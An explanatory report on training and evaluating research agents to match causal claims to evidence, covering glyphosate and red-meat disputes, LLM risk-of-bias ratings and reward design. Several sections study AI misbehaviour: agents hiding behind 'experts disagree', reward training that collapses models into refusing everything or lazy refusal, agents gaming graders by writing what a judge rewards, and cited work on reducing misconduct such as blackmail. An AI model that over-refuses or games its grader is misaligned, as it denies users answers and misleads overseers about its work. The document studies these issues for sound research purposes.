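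In September 2026 US agencies expanded their review of the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate (Gillam, 2026, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*). Two months later the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses, and readers drew opposite conclusions from them. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, presents them as evidence against the EPA's position. Health Nerd (2026) argues in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that they contain no new data and give little support for a link. In December, *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (PBS News, 2026) still described researchers as divided.

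The US Supreme Court ruled for Bayer, the manufacturer of glyphosate, in June 2026, but Maurin (2026) explains in *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* that the case was about jurisdiction, not cancer. An agent would be wrong to count the ruling as evidence that glyphosate is safe.

### Red meat

In 2019 NutriRECS, an international group that writes dietary guidelines, used GRADE to assess the evidence on red and processed meat. Its reviews covered dozens of cohorts with millions of participants. Eating three fewer servings of red meat a week was associated with about 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people over a lifetime. There were few randomised trials, and the largest by far assigned nearly 49,000 American women to either a low-fat diet or their usual one. Meat intake differed only modestly between the two groups, so the trial was a weak test of meat's effects.

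Because almost all the useful evidence was observational, the group rated its certainty as low or very low. It also reviewed surveys suggesting that meat eaters enjoy meat and are reluctant to give it up. Eleven of the 14 panel members voted to suggest that adults continue eating as much red and processed meat as they do now, and three voted to suggest eating less. The group called its recommendation weak.

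Nutrition epidemiologists at Harvard and elsewhere objected strongly, and some asked the journal to withdraw the papers before publication. They argued that GRADE suits drugs better than diets, because researchers cannot assign people to eat steak for decades. They said cohort studies with consistent results deserve more confidence than GRADE gives them when short trials measuring cholesterol and known mechanisms support the same conclusion. They also said GRADE would rate the evidence for much other advice on diet, exercise and pollution as weak.

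The two sides mostly accepted the same associations but weighed cohort studies differently, largely because GRADE starts observational evidence at a low level of certainty. Agreeing on the rating would not have settled the advice. Even if everyone agreed that eating less meat "probably reduces" cancer deaths slightly, a person who loves meat could reasonably decide that 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 people was too small a benefit. A health ministry could reasonably advise cutting down even on low-certainty evidence, because the same figure means 7,000 fewer deaths in a million people.

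NutriRECS took the individual's point of view and left out animal welfare and the environment, while many of its critics were concerned with public health. Much of the disagreement over advice therefore came from answering different questions. The two sides also disagreed about certainty because they weighed kinds of evidence differently.

IARC classified processed meat as carcinogenic in 2015. That classification is about whether processed meat causes cancer, not how many cases it causes, so it is compatible with telling an individual that the risk is small. It does conflict with giving a low rating to the evidence that processed meat has any effect.

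Both sides can cite later work. In 2022 Lescinsky and colleagues found weak evidence linking unprocessed red meat to bowel cancer, breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease. In 2024 Wang and colleagues analysed one American survey in 1,208 defensible ways. Only 48 gave a statistically significant effect on deaths, and in 40 of those, people who ate more red meat died less often. As with the collections of analyses that Hullman discusses, counting the results doesn't establish which is true, and every analysis relied on what people in the same survey said they ate.

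### How consistently people and models judge bias

Glyphosate and red meat are famous partly because experts disagree about them, so they could give an exaggerated picture of expert disagreement. Judging a trial's risk of bias is routine, and many researchers have measured how well reviewers agree on it. Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers rate each area, and the trial overall, as low risk, some concerns or high risk. An older tool, RoB 1, has similar categories.

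*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier estimates that human reviewers agree on between 16% and 81% of ratings. ChatGPT‐4o matched published human ratings on 50.7% of 75 trials. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models on 100 trials with each tool. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested three models on 97 trials and got a very different result.

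| Who rated the trials | What they rated | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people, compared with one another (cited by Nyrhi and colleagues) | RoB 2 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Four models, compared with published ratings (Nyrhi and colleagues) | RoB 2, overall rating | 0.06–0.13 |
| The same four models | RoB 1, all seven of its areas | 0.27–0.39 |
| GPT-5, compared with published ratings (Liang and colleagues) | RoB 2, overall rating | 0.78–0.81 |
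| GPT-3.5, in the same test | RoB 2, overall rating | 0.42–0.47 |

Better models can't be the main reason for the gap. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than o3, but it had a kappa of at least 0.42, while o3 had a kappa of 0.06 when Nyrhi and colleagues tested it.

Part of the gap comes from the use of different versions of kappa. Nyrhi and colleagues used the unweighted version, which treats "low" against "some concerns" as a complete disagreement. Liang and colleagues used weighted versions, which give ratings one level apart half credit (linear weights) or three-quarters credit (quadratic weights). For GPT-4o's 75 ratings, the three versions give 0.22, 0.29 and 0.35.

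Kappa also falls when one rating dominates. If two reviewers each call half of 100 trials high risk and agree on 90, kappa is 0.80. If each calls only 10 trials high risk and they still agree on 90, it is 0.44. Nyrhi and colleagues warn that this effect may make their models look worse than they were. A measure less sensitive to it gave 0.17 to 0.45 for RoB 2, still far below 0.8.

The tests also used different reference answers. All 97 trials in Liang and colleagues' test came from one Cochrane review, so the answers reflect one team's habits. The RoB 2 trials in Nyrhi and colleagues' test came from six meta-analyses, whose teams may have drawn the line between "low" and "some concerns" in different places. If they did, no model could match them all. The methods differed too. Liang and colleagues took the models through the tool's detailed sub-questions, while Nyrhi and colleagues uploaded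 papers to an ordinary chat window with a standard prompt. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the results. A kappa of 0.8 on one review is not good evidence that GPT-5 would do as well on another.

A high kappa also doesn't show that the model used the trial report. Liang and colleagues searched each report for passages that backed GPT-5's answers and found support for about 64% of them. The true share may be higher, because the search could have missed some passages, and the share rose when the search supplied more text. The check also wasn't fully independent, because GPT-5 did it.

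Agreement depends heavily on the kind of judgement. GPT-5's linear kappa was 0.70 for randomisation but 0.31 for measurement of the outcome. GPT-4o matched people on 78.7% of ratings for randomisation. Researchers often report how they randomised patients, but they rarely report whether a patient who knew their treatment would have described their pain differently, so the reviewer has to judge that.

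*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it asked only whether 17 papers had reported certain information. Two models agreed perfectly with people on whether a paper stated its objectives. But one model agreed with the senior reviewer less often than chance would predict on whether a paper explained how it had handled patients who dropped out. The researchers suggest that the models looked for an explicit statement, while an experienced reader could infer the answer from a table or flowchart.

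Doctors can also disagree about whether evidence has been applied correctly. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians marked a model's answers about patients' laboratory results. They agreed less on whether an answer applied the evidence correctly (kappa for individual physicians was 0.48 to 0.69) than on whether it identified the right evidence (0.64 to 0.81). These estimates are imprecise because the model rarely identified the right evidence, but the disagreement matters for research agents, whose conclusions depend on applying evidence as well as finding it.

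### What counts as a right answer

A benchmark for risk of bias usually stores one published rating for each trial. Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would rate a trial "high risk" and 40% would rate it "some concerns". Across many such trials, a model that always gives the more common rating will match the stored ratings about 60% of the time. A model that matches 90% of them has probably learned the habits of the team that assigned the ratings, or has seen the published review. Training a model to match these ratings would teach it to treat one team's habits as facts.

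Some disagreement comes from badly worded questions, which a developer can fix. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) studied a checklist for papers that sort people into groups by how they change over time. One item was whether a paper reported the size of each group "for all models tested". The language models often marked this item as met after finding the sizes for one statistical model, while people required the sizes for every model. The researchers split that item in two and clarified or removed others. On the same papers, agreement between people and the language models (kappa) rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. Some of the gain must come from dropping hard items, but the approach takes little work and would suit a specification's own rules.

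Agreement can also rise because software makes a choice for all its users, who will then agree on the wrong answer if that choice is wrong. Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, surveyed 13 trained assessors who had rated certainty with both GRADE and CINeMA, a partly automated alternative with some choices built in. In the earlier test of their ratings, agreement ranged from 0.49 with GRADE to 0.73 with CINeMA, although CINeMA did badly on a large, complicated set of comparisons. The assessors found GRADE slow and open to subjectivity, but said it let them see how they had reached each rating. They found CINeMA quicker but harder to follow.

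### Four policies for a contested case

Suppose a user asks an agent whether glyphosate causes cancer. IARC classed it as probably carcinogenic, while EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and the EPA did not class it as a carcinogen. A developer could choose among four policies for how the agent answers.

| Policy | What the agent writes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Glyphosate does not cause cancer" | Hides the dispute and overstates the majority's own view |
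| Distribution of labels | "One of four agencies considers it probably carcinogenic" | Readers may take 25% as the probability that it causes cancer |
| Naming the scheme behind each verdict | "IARC accepted trends in mouse tumours as sufficient evidence, while EFSA attributed them to chance or toxicity" | Takes more space and leaves the reader without a verdict |
| Declining a verdict | "Experts disagree, so no conclusion is possible" | Throws away what the experts agree on |

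Which verdict has the majority depends on whose judgments are counted. The two European agencies apply the same classification rules, so their verdicts are not independent. Counting individual authors would reverse the majority, since the paper by Portier and colleagues has 94 authors and the one by Tarazona and colleagues has seven.

A distribution of verdicts works better when many trained reviewers have judged the same trial separately. A test can then reward a model for reporting how the reviewers split. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated probability of "high risk" and the verdict of a randomly chosen reviewer (1 for high risk, 0 otherwise). If 60% of reviewers say high risk, the average penalty is 0.24 for a model that states 60% and 0.40 for one that states 100%.

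For glyphosate, the agent should start by naming the scheme, so the reader learns which step is in dispute and what would change the answer. Hullman similarly wants developers of AI review tools to treat their signals of quality as "contestable decision policies" with stated assumptions. The agent should then give its own verdict under the scheme in its specification. If that scheme is GRADE, the human studies start at low certainty. If the agent found no good explanation for their conflicting results, it would lower the rating further and write that the evidence is very uncertain about whether glyphosate causes lymphoma. A user who prefers IARC's rules can see why IARC's answer differs.

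### Hiding behind disagreement

An agent could abuse this policy to avoid giving verdicts. Almost every causal claim has some qualified critic, so "experts disagree" is nearly always a true and safe answer. In 1958 an agent could have cited Fisher, one of the best statisticians alive, and declined to say whether smoking causes lung cancer. Companies that sell harmful products also have an interest in prolonging disputes. If developers punish wrong verdicts more than missing ones, they will push agents towards answering that experts disagree.

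Reporting a disagreement should require more work from the agent than giving a verdict. The agent has to identify the step where the experts disagree, check whether the objection holds up against the evidence, and still state a verdict under its own scheme. Fisher's objection fails because he had no evidence that any gene was tied to smoking as closely as the Cornfield inequality requires. EFSA's objection to the mouse tumour evidence is harder to dismiss, because chance is a plausible explanation when researchers run so many tests.

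Someone still has to judge which objections have failed. But developers can test whether an agent is evading the question by asking it about both open disputes and settled questions that still have prominent dissenters. An agent that answers "experts disagree" to both kinds is not using the evidence to tell them apart.

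## Training an agent to match its claims to its evidence

Developers can apply a rule about claims in four ways. They can put it in the agent's instructions, or add a separate check before a claim goes out. They can also teach it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of good answers, or by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the agent's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An agent that answers "experts disagree" to every hard question may have learned to do so because its developer rewarded that answer.

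Only the separate check can guarantee anything about the published text, because it can block every sentence whose verb doesn't match the declared certainty rating. The rating itself may still be wrong. Instructions take the least work, but models may not follow them. In the MedEvidence test, for instance, telling models to grade each study's evidence did not make them noticeably more sceptical. Fine-tuning makes a behaviour more likely in cases that resemble the examples, but the examples usually fit several rules, and the model may learn the wrong one. Reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate, but it improves whatever the grader measures, even if that differs from the intended behaviour.

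### When refusing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away L points for a wrong one and gives 0 for a refusal. This is the same calculation as for acting on uncertain evidence, with a gain of 1 and a loss of L, so answering pays on average when the probability p of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for errors, a model scores best by always guessing. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of 4, only when it is at least 80% sure.

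A research agent can usually make a safer claim than the causal one. Suppose "takers had fewer heart attacks" is certain to be right and earns 1 point, while "the supplement prevents heart attacks" earns 3 if right and loses 6 if wrong. If the causal claim has probability p of being right, it earns 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 points on average, which is more than 1 only when p is above 7/9, or about 78%. If the only alternative were a refusal worth 0, the threshold would be about 67%. It is higher here because the agent gives up a guaranteed point to make the causal claim.

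The same method can set thresholds for hedged verbs. If "probably prevents" earns 2 points when right and loses 1 point when wrong, its average score is 3p − 1. The agent should then state only the association when p is below 2/3, write "probably prevents" when p is between 2/3 and 5/6, and write "prevents" when p is above 5/6.

These thresholds apply to an agent that knows p and chooses the best option. Training may not produce one.

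### How training can miss the threshold

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of reward can teach a model to refuse everything. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5 points, a refusal earns 0, and the model is right 60% of the time. Answering every question then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2 points on average, which is worse than refusing every question. The best policy is to answer only the questions where the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. But training also adjusts the model's general tendency to answer, which affects all questions, and most of the early feedback lowers it. Once the model rarely answers, it rarely gets the feedback that would teach it to answer the easy questions.

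Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull the model back. Che and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this pull weakens along with the reward signal. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.2 towards 0, so the training chart appears to show improvement.

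In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions within ten training steps, even though it could still solve them. A larger model recovered later, in a single run. Ordinary language models don't meet all the conditions of the proof, so the proof doesn't show that collapse is inevitable for them. But *KARL* (2026) reports a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and refusals.

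A common training method can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If four out of five answers are refusals, the fifth gets an adjusted score of +2 when right and −2 when wrong, whatever the original penalty was. A penalty of 4.5 then works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls from 82% to 50%. In the supplement example, if four answers state the association and the fifth makes the causal claim, scores of +3 and −6 also become +2 and −2, and the threshold for claiming a cause drops from 78% to 50%.

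Che and colleagues recommend that the model always give an answer and a probability c that the answer is right. The grader subtracts (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. This penalty, known as the *Brier score*, is the same one used for reporting how reviewers split. It is lowest on average when c equals p, the actual probability that the answer is right. The developer then chooses a threshold and withholds answers whose c falls below it.

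Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that leaving the decision whether to answer to a separate classifier works well. They trained three open models only for accuracy on factual questions, then used a small classifier to read each model's internal activity and withhold answers that were probably wrong. They compared this with three methods that train the model itself to refuse, and they matched how often each system answered, because a model can look accurate just by answering very few questions. At matched rates, using the classifier gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, the best of the three methods, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than the other two. TruthRL still did better in 10 of its 27 comparisons.

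The separate check was also much easier to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for refusing to answer. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. But in eight of nine settings, changing the reward changed the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points.

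Other papers have tried to improve the reward itself. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the fixed reward for refusing with one that depends on how often the model gets the question right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) similarly gives search agents a smaller reward for refusing questions they can probably answer. These agents tend towards "lazy refusal" because refusing takes less work than searching. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for refusing reduced errors without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closest to informed refusal, because it trains a model to decline an unanswerable question and then name the missing information or ask for it.

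These methods mostly concern whether an answer is true. Zhang and colleagues did not test agents or models with access to documents, and their classifier would probably approve a well-known fact even if the agent had ignored its data.

### Why the reward must depend on the evidence

Suppose an agent receives a small survey that shows more lung cancer among smokers and records nothing else. The agent is already 99% sure from the literature that smoking causes lung cancer. If the grader rewards true claims, "smoking causes lung cancer" earns 9 × 0.99 − 6 = 2.91 points on average, and it would earn the same if the survey were blank. Training on this reward would strengthen the habit that Kate Zhang and Yuante Li found in biology agents, which kept naming the expected gene even after that gene's data was removed.

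The grader should instead score whether the supplied evidence supports the claim. The agent can still use the literature on smoking, but it has to cite that literature as part of the evidence. If the agent has only the survey, it should report only the association.

One way to train this is with paired cases, two versions of a study that differ in a single fact that changes what the agent may assert:

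- People chose whether to take the supplement, or a lottery decided.
- Researchers recorded exercise before anyone took the supplement, or a year afterwards.
- Staff could see which group the next volunteer would join, or they couldn't.
- Researchers measured inflammation, or they only cited a paper about it.

The table applies the earlier scores to the first pair, assuming the lottery version is a large, well-run trial. A causal claim earns 3 if the evidence supports it and loses 6 if it doesn't, while a claim of association always earns 1.

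| What the agent does | People chose | A lottery decided | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims an effect | −6 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Always states the association | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims an effect only after the lottery | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent that uses the deciding fact scores highest. If the grader had rewarded claims for being true and the supplement worked, the agent that always claims an effect would have earned 3 points both times and come first.

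A model could still learn a shortcut, such as claiming an effect whenever the word "random" appears. Some pairs should therefore use the word in both versions, with one describing a randomised trial and the other a random sample of people who chose to take the supplement. In other pairs, the developer should change only an irrelevant detail, such as the town where the study took place, and reward the agent for keeping its verdict. Inventing names for drugs and genes would make the agent less able to rely on what it remembers about real ones. Where experts dispute whether the changed fact matters, the developer should leave the pair out or reward the agent for reporting the dispute.

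None of the experiments below tests this proposal directly, but they test parts of it.

### Criticising the reasoning instead of the answer

Chang's study of sycophancy and scepticism includes a mitigation called Recursive Causal Audit, in which a second model judges each answer without knowing the right one. An answer passes if it meets four conditions:

- It contains all the required parts.
- Its parts do not contradict one another.
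- Its verdict follows from its reasoning.
- It does not rest only on the user's opinion.

If an answer fails, the first model tries again with the judge's criticism and an instruction to be highly sceptical. On later attempts, it must also list the variables, its assumptions and the evidence that would change its verdict. The newer models needed 1.8 retries on average, and GPT-3.5 needed 3.4.

The audit can catch a model that identifies a confounder and then endorses the claim anyway, but Chang acknowledges that an answer that is wrong and consistent will pass. When the retries run out, the system returns the best failed attempt, so a developer who wants a guarantee that every answer passed the audit would have to block it. Chang reports that the audit improved results on counterfactual questions and that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often, but did not test which part of the procedure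 was responsible. Some of the improvement could have come just from having several attempts.

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) use criticism with more causal content. Their critic looks for confounders the model never considered and associations it treated as effects. They gave this criticism to models that had wrongly accepted causal claims in CausalT5k, and compared it with asking "Are you sure?"

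| Model | Errors corrected after "Are you sure?" | Errors corrected after causal criticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

These conditions are favourable because the model was told that its answer was wrong and given criticism that drew on the benchmark's own explanation of the flaw. In another experiment in the paper, also on 170 GPT-4 Turbo errors, the correction rate was only 64.1%.

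A harder test used a critic that was given only the story and the model's reasoning. Its feedback corrected 55.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, compared with 34.5% for similar criticism without causal vocabulary. In about 300 tests on the two models, this critic never made a model abandon a right answer, whereas telling the model it was wrong had made it abandon one in 10% to 31% of cases.

The causal content of criticism mattered less for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang and Geng compared causal criticism with non-causal criticism of the same length. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% of its errors after causal criticism and 52.8% after non-causal criticism. GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9% and 74.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A structured prompt to reconsider may be enough for some models to correct their errors.

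### When an agent's own action is an intervention

Chang and Geng also want to train agents on the results of their own experiments. They prove that an agent setting a variable counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense if the agent's choice doesn't depend on whatever normally determines that variable. An agent testing whether a new training method improves models is intervening if it assigns the method at random, but it creates a confounder if it gives the method to models that already look promising. Their condition covers only the usual causes of the variable, but the choice must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the result. For example, an agent that used the new method only on easy tasks would also be misled.

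Rewording a prompt to study a model's reasoning doesn't count, in their view, because the same process carries out the change and responds to it.

Chang and Geng then simulated a world where a hidden factor affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. A learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99% confident that X causes Y. A learner that also recorded the results of interventions dropped to 1% confidence within about 50 rounds. Over 500 rounds, total loss was 349 for the first learner and 9 for the second. Much of this gap comes from the simulation's design, since only the second learner used experimental results to revise its causal beliefs. The simulation shows why a reward based on outcomes alone can't correct a false causal belief, but Chang and Geng have not yet trained a language model this way.

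### Observational records that suppress experimental ones

Giving a model experimental evidence may not be enough if it also sees observational evidence. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented worlds described by numbers. In each of the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raised Y. The models saw four records from a world and predicted what would happen to Y if someone set X.

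All the models in the table trained only on questions about interventions, but the records they saw differed.

| Records supplied | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observational, half experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experimental only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Each experimental record contains chance variation, so even a perfect reader of the records would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. The four errors in the last row do not exceed that rate.

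With only observational records, the model could not have known the direction, and it should have said that the evidence was insufficient. The case with both kinds of records is more worrying, because the model had useful evidence but often followed the misleading observational records. When Xun deleted those records at test time, without retraining the model, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. With the observational records kept and the experimental ones doubled, it was right in 4 of 8. These follow-up tests are tiny, but they suggest that the model had learned to use experiments and that the observational records interfered.

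A model with 0.93 billion parameters showed the same pattern. It reversed the direction of the effect in 31.8% of worlds with mixed records and in 6% with experimental records alone. Even with experimental records alone, it was right in only 14 of 50 worlds, mostly because it predicted almost no effect.

These models differ greatly from a research agent reading papers, but an agent with ten cohort studies and one sound trial could make the same mistake. A developer can guard against this with little effort by having the agent write down what the trial shows before it sees the cohort studies, then read them and explain any change to its conclusion. The developer could also build paired cases, add misleading observational records to one version, and reward the agent for keeping the direction that the trial supports.

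### Training calibrated beliefs

An agent also needs to learn how much each new result should change its confidence in a claim. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) builds 96,000 training cases from published biology. Each case has a hypothesis, such as that a specific drug lowers the activity of a specific gene in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. A separate result, withheld from the model, determines the correct answer.

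Half the hypotheses are true, so always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, rating a random true one above a random false one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively, but the probabilities they stated were generally too low. Telling models to start from 50% reduced this underestimation a little but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

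Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, with scores that reward honest probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. After training, the model did no better when it reasoned in writing before stating a probability.

They also measured how much each new result changed a model's belief, and found that models overreact. Suppose a result raises a model's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 4. If outcomes justify a change only half as large in log odds, the odds should have doubled, raising the model's confidence to 67%. Training reduced the overreaction. Measuring the change also separates what a research agent believed beforehand from what the evidence added. For example, if an agent is 99% sure of a claim both before and after reading a survey, the survey added little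 to its confidence.

The training only partly transferred to new areas. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of three areas of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on drug experiments and 26% on genetic association studies. An agent could therefore learn general caution from one field but still need training in another to know which evidence matters there.

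An agent also cannot tell from a good probability alone whether to write "causes" or "is associated with". Many of these hypotheses predict the result of a new experiment, and observational evidence can help the agent predict that result without establishing a cause.

### Whether a written specification transfers

A developer can't write training cases for every kind of study, so the agent has to learn something from the specification that also applies to studies unlike those it was trained on. The evidence on such generalization comes from training models to avoid serious misconduct, such as blackmail, rather than to make careful causal claims.

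In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on examples of good behavior in situations much like the test. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice based on Anthropic's written principles, produced an equally large improvement despite looking little like the test. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader assessment.

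Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents explaining a specification before showing them examples of good behaviour. In one experiment, they trained one model on documents that attributed preferences for certain cheeses to affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to American culture. They then trained both models on identical examples of those preferences. The first model came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The examples fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

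The same method reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. Li and colleagues also found that, in one model, the share of answers that twisted a rule to justify harm fell from 20% when the specification gave rules alone to 2% when it also gave reasons. A specification of the same total length that gave more detailed rules instead of reasons reduced the share to 12%.

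OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well. This improved its answers to questions close to the documents, but the effect faded after training in mathematics and coding, and it made no clear difference in tests where the model acted as an agent. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI used stories about good behaviour instead of explanations of a specification, and did not then train the model on examples of good behaviour.

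For causal claims, a specification should probably explain its rules, and training should probably include worked examples. Explaining how confounding works, with examples of when researchers can rule it out, might help the agent assess studies that the rules don't cover. A developer would still need to test the agent on fields and study designs absent from training.

### Over-refusal and gaming the grader

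Even a reward that depends on the evidence can produce over-refusal if most training cases contain weak evidence. With the earlier scores, an agent that always states the association earns 1 point per case. An agent that reads the evidence perfectly earns an average of 1 + 2s points, where s is the share of cases that support a causal claim. That is 2 points when half the cases support one but only 1.2 when 10% do, so at 10% training adds little reward for telling the two kinds of case apart. A prompt to be highly sceptical, like the one in Chang's audit, adds to the problem. Chang warns that too strong a version makes models refuse too much.

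A grader that gives points for mentioning confounding will train agents to mention it in every paper. With paired cases, the grader can withhold points for any caveat the agent includes in both versions.

Scores for reasoning can improve much more than the answers do. Chang and Geng tested their procedure on GPT-4o against a deliberately faulty version. The judge found rung collapse in 10.3% of cases with the proper procedure and 60.3% with the faulty one, but accuracy differed by only about 8 percentage points. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the reasoning improved without changing many verdicts or the model learned to write what the judge rewards.

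Failures are hardest to detect when the grader makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the grader approves a kind of unsupported causal claim with probability e. The claim then scores 9e − 6 on average, which beats the safer claim of an association when e is above 7/9. A grader that is right about nearly everything else might still approve adjusting for exercise in every case, even when the supplement is what gets people to exercise. Training would then teach the agent the same error, and the agent's scores would rise as it learned.

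Kutasov and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they tried to select good training examples with a model that Anthropic used to score answers. The results were worse than with a simpler filter. They think the scoring model was too similar to Claude and shared its poor sense of how to behave in those situations.

Using a different model as the grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones. Zhang and colleagues used one model to grade answers in training and another to grade the final test. This keeps the trained model from raising its test score by exploiting quirks of the first grader, but the model could still benefit from errors that both graders make. Simulated studies are a stronger safeguard, because the developer builds in the causal structure and doesn't need a model to judge it. For real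 studies, experts should check a random sample of the claims that the grader approved, because checking only the rejected claims would miss the errors that the grader shares with the agent.
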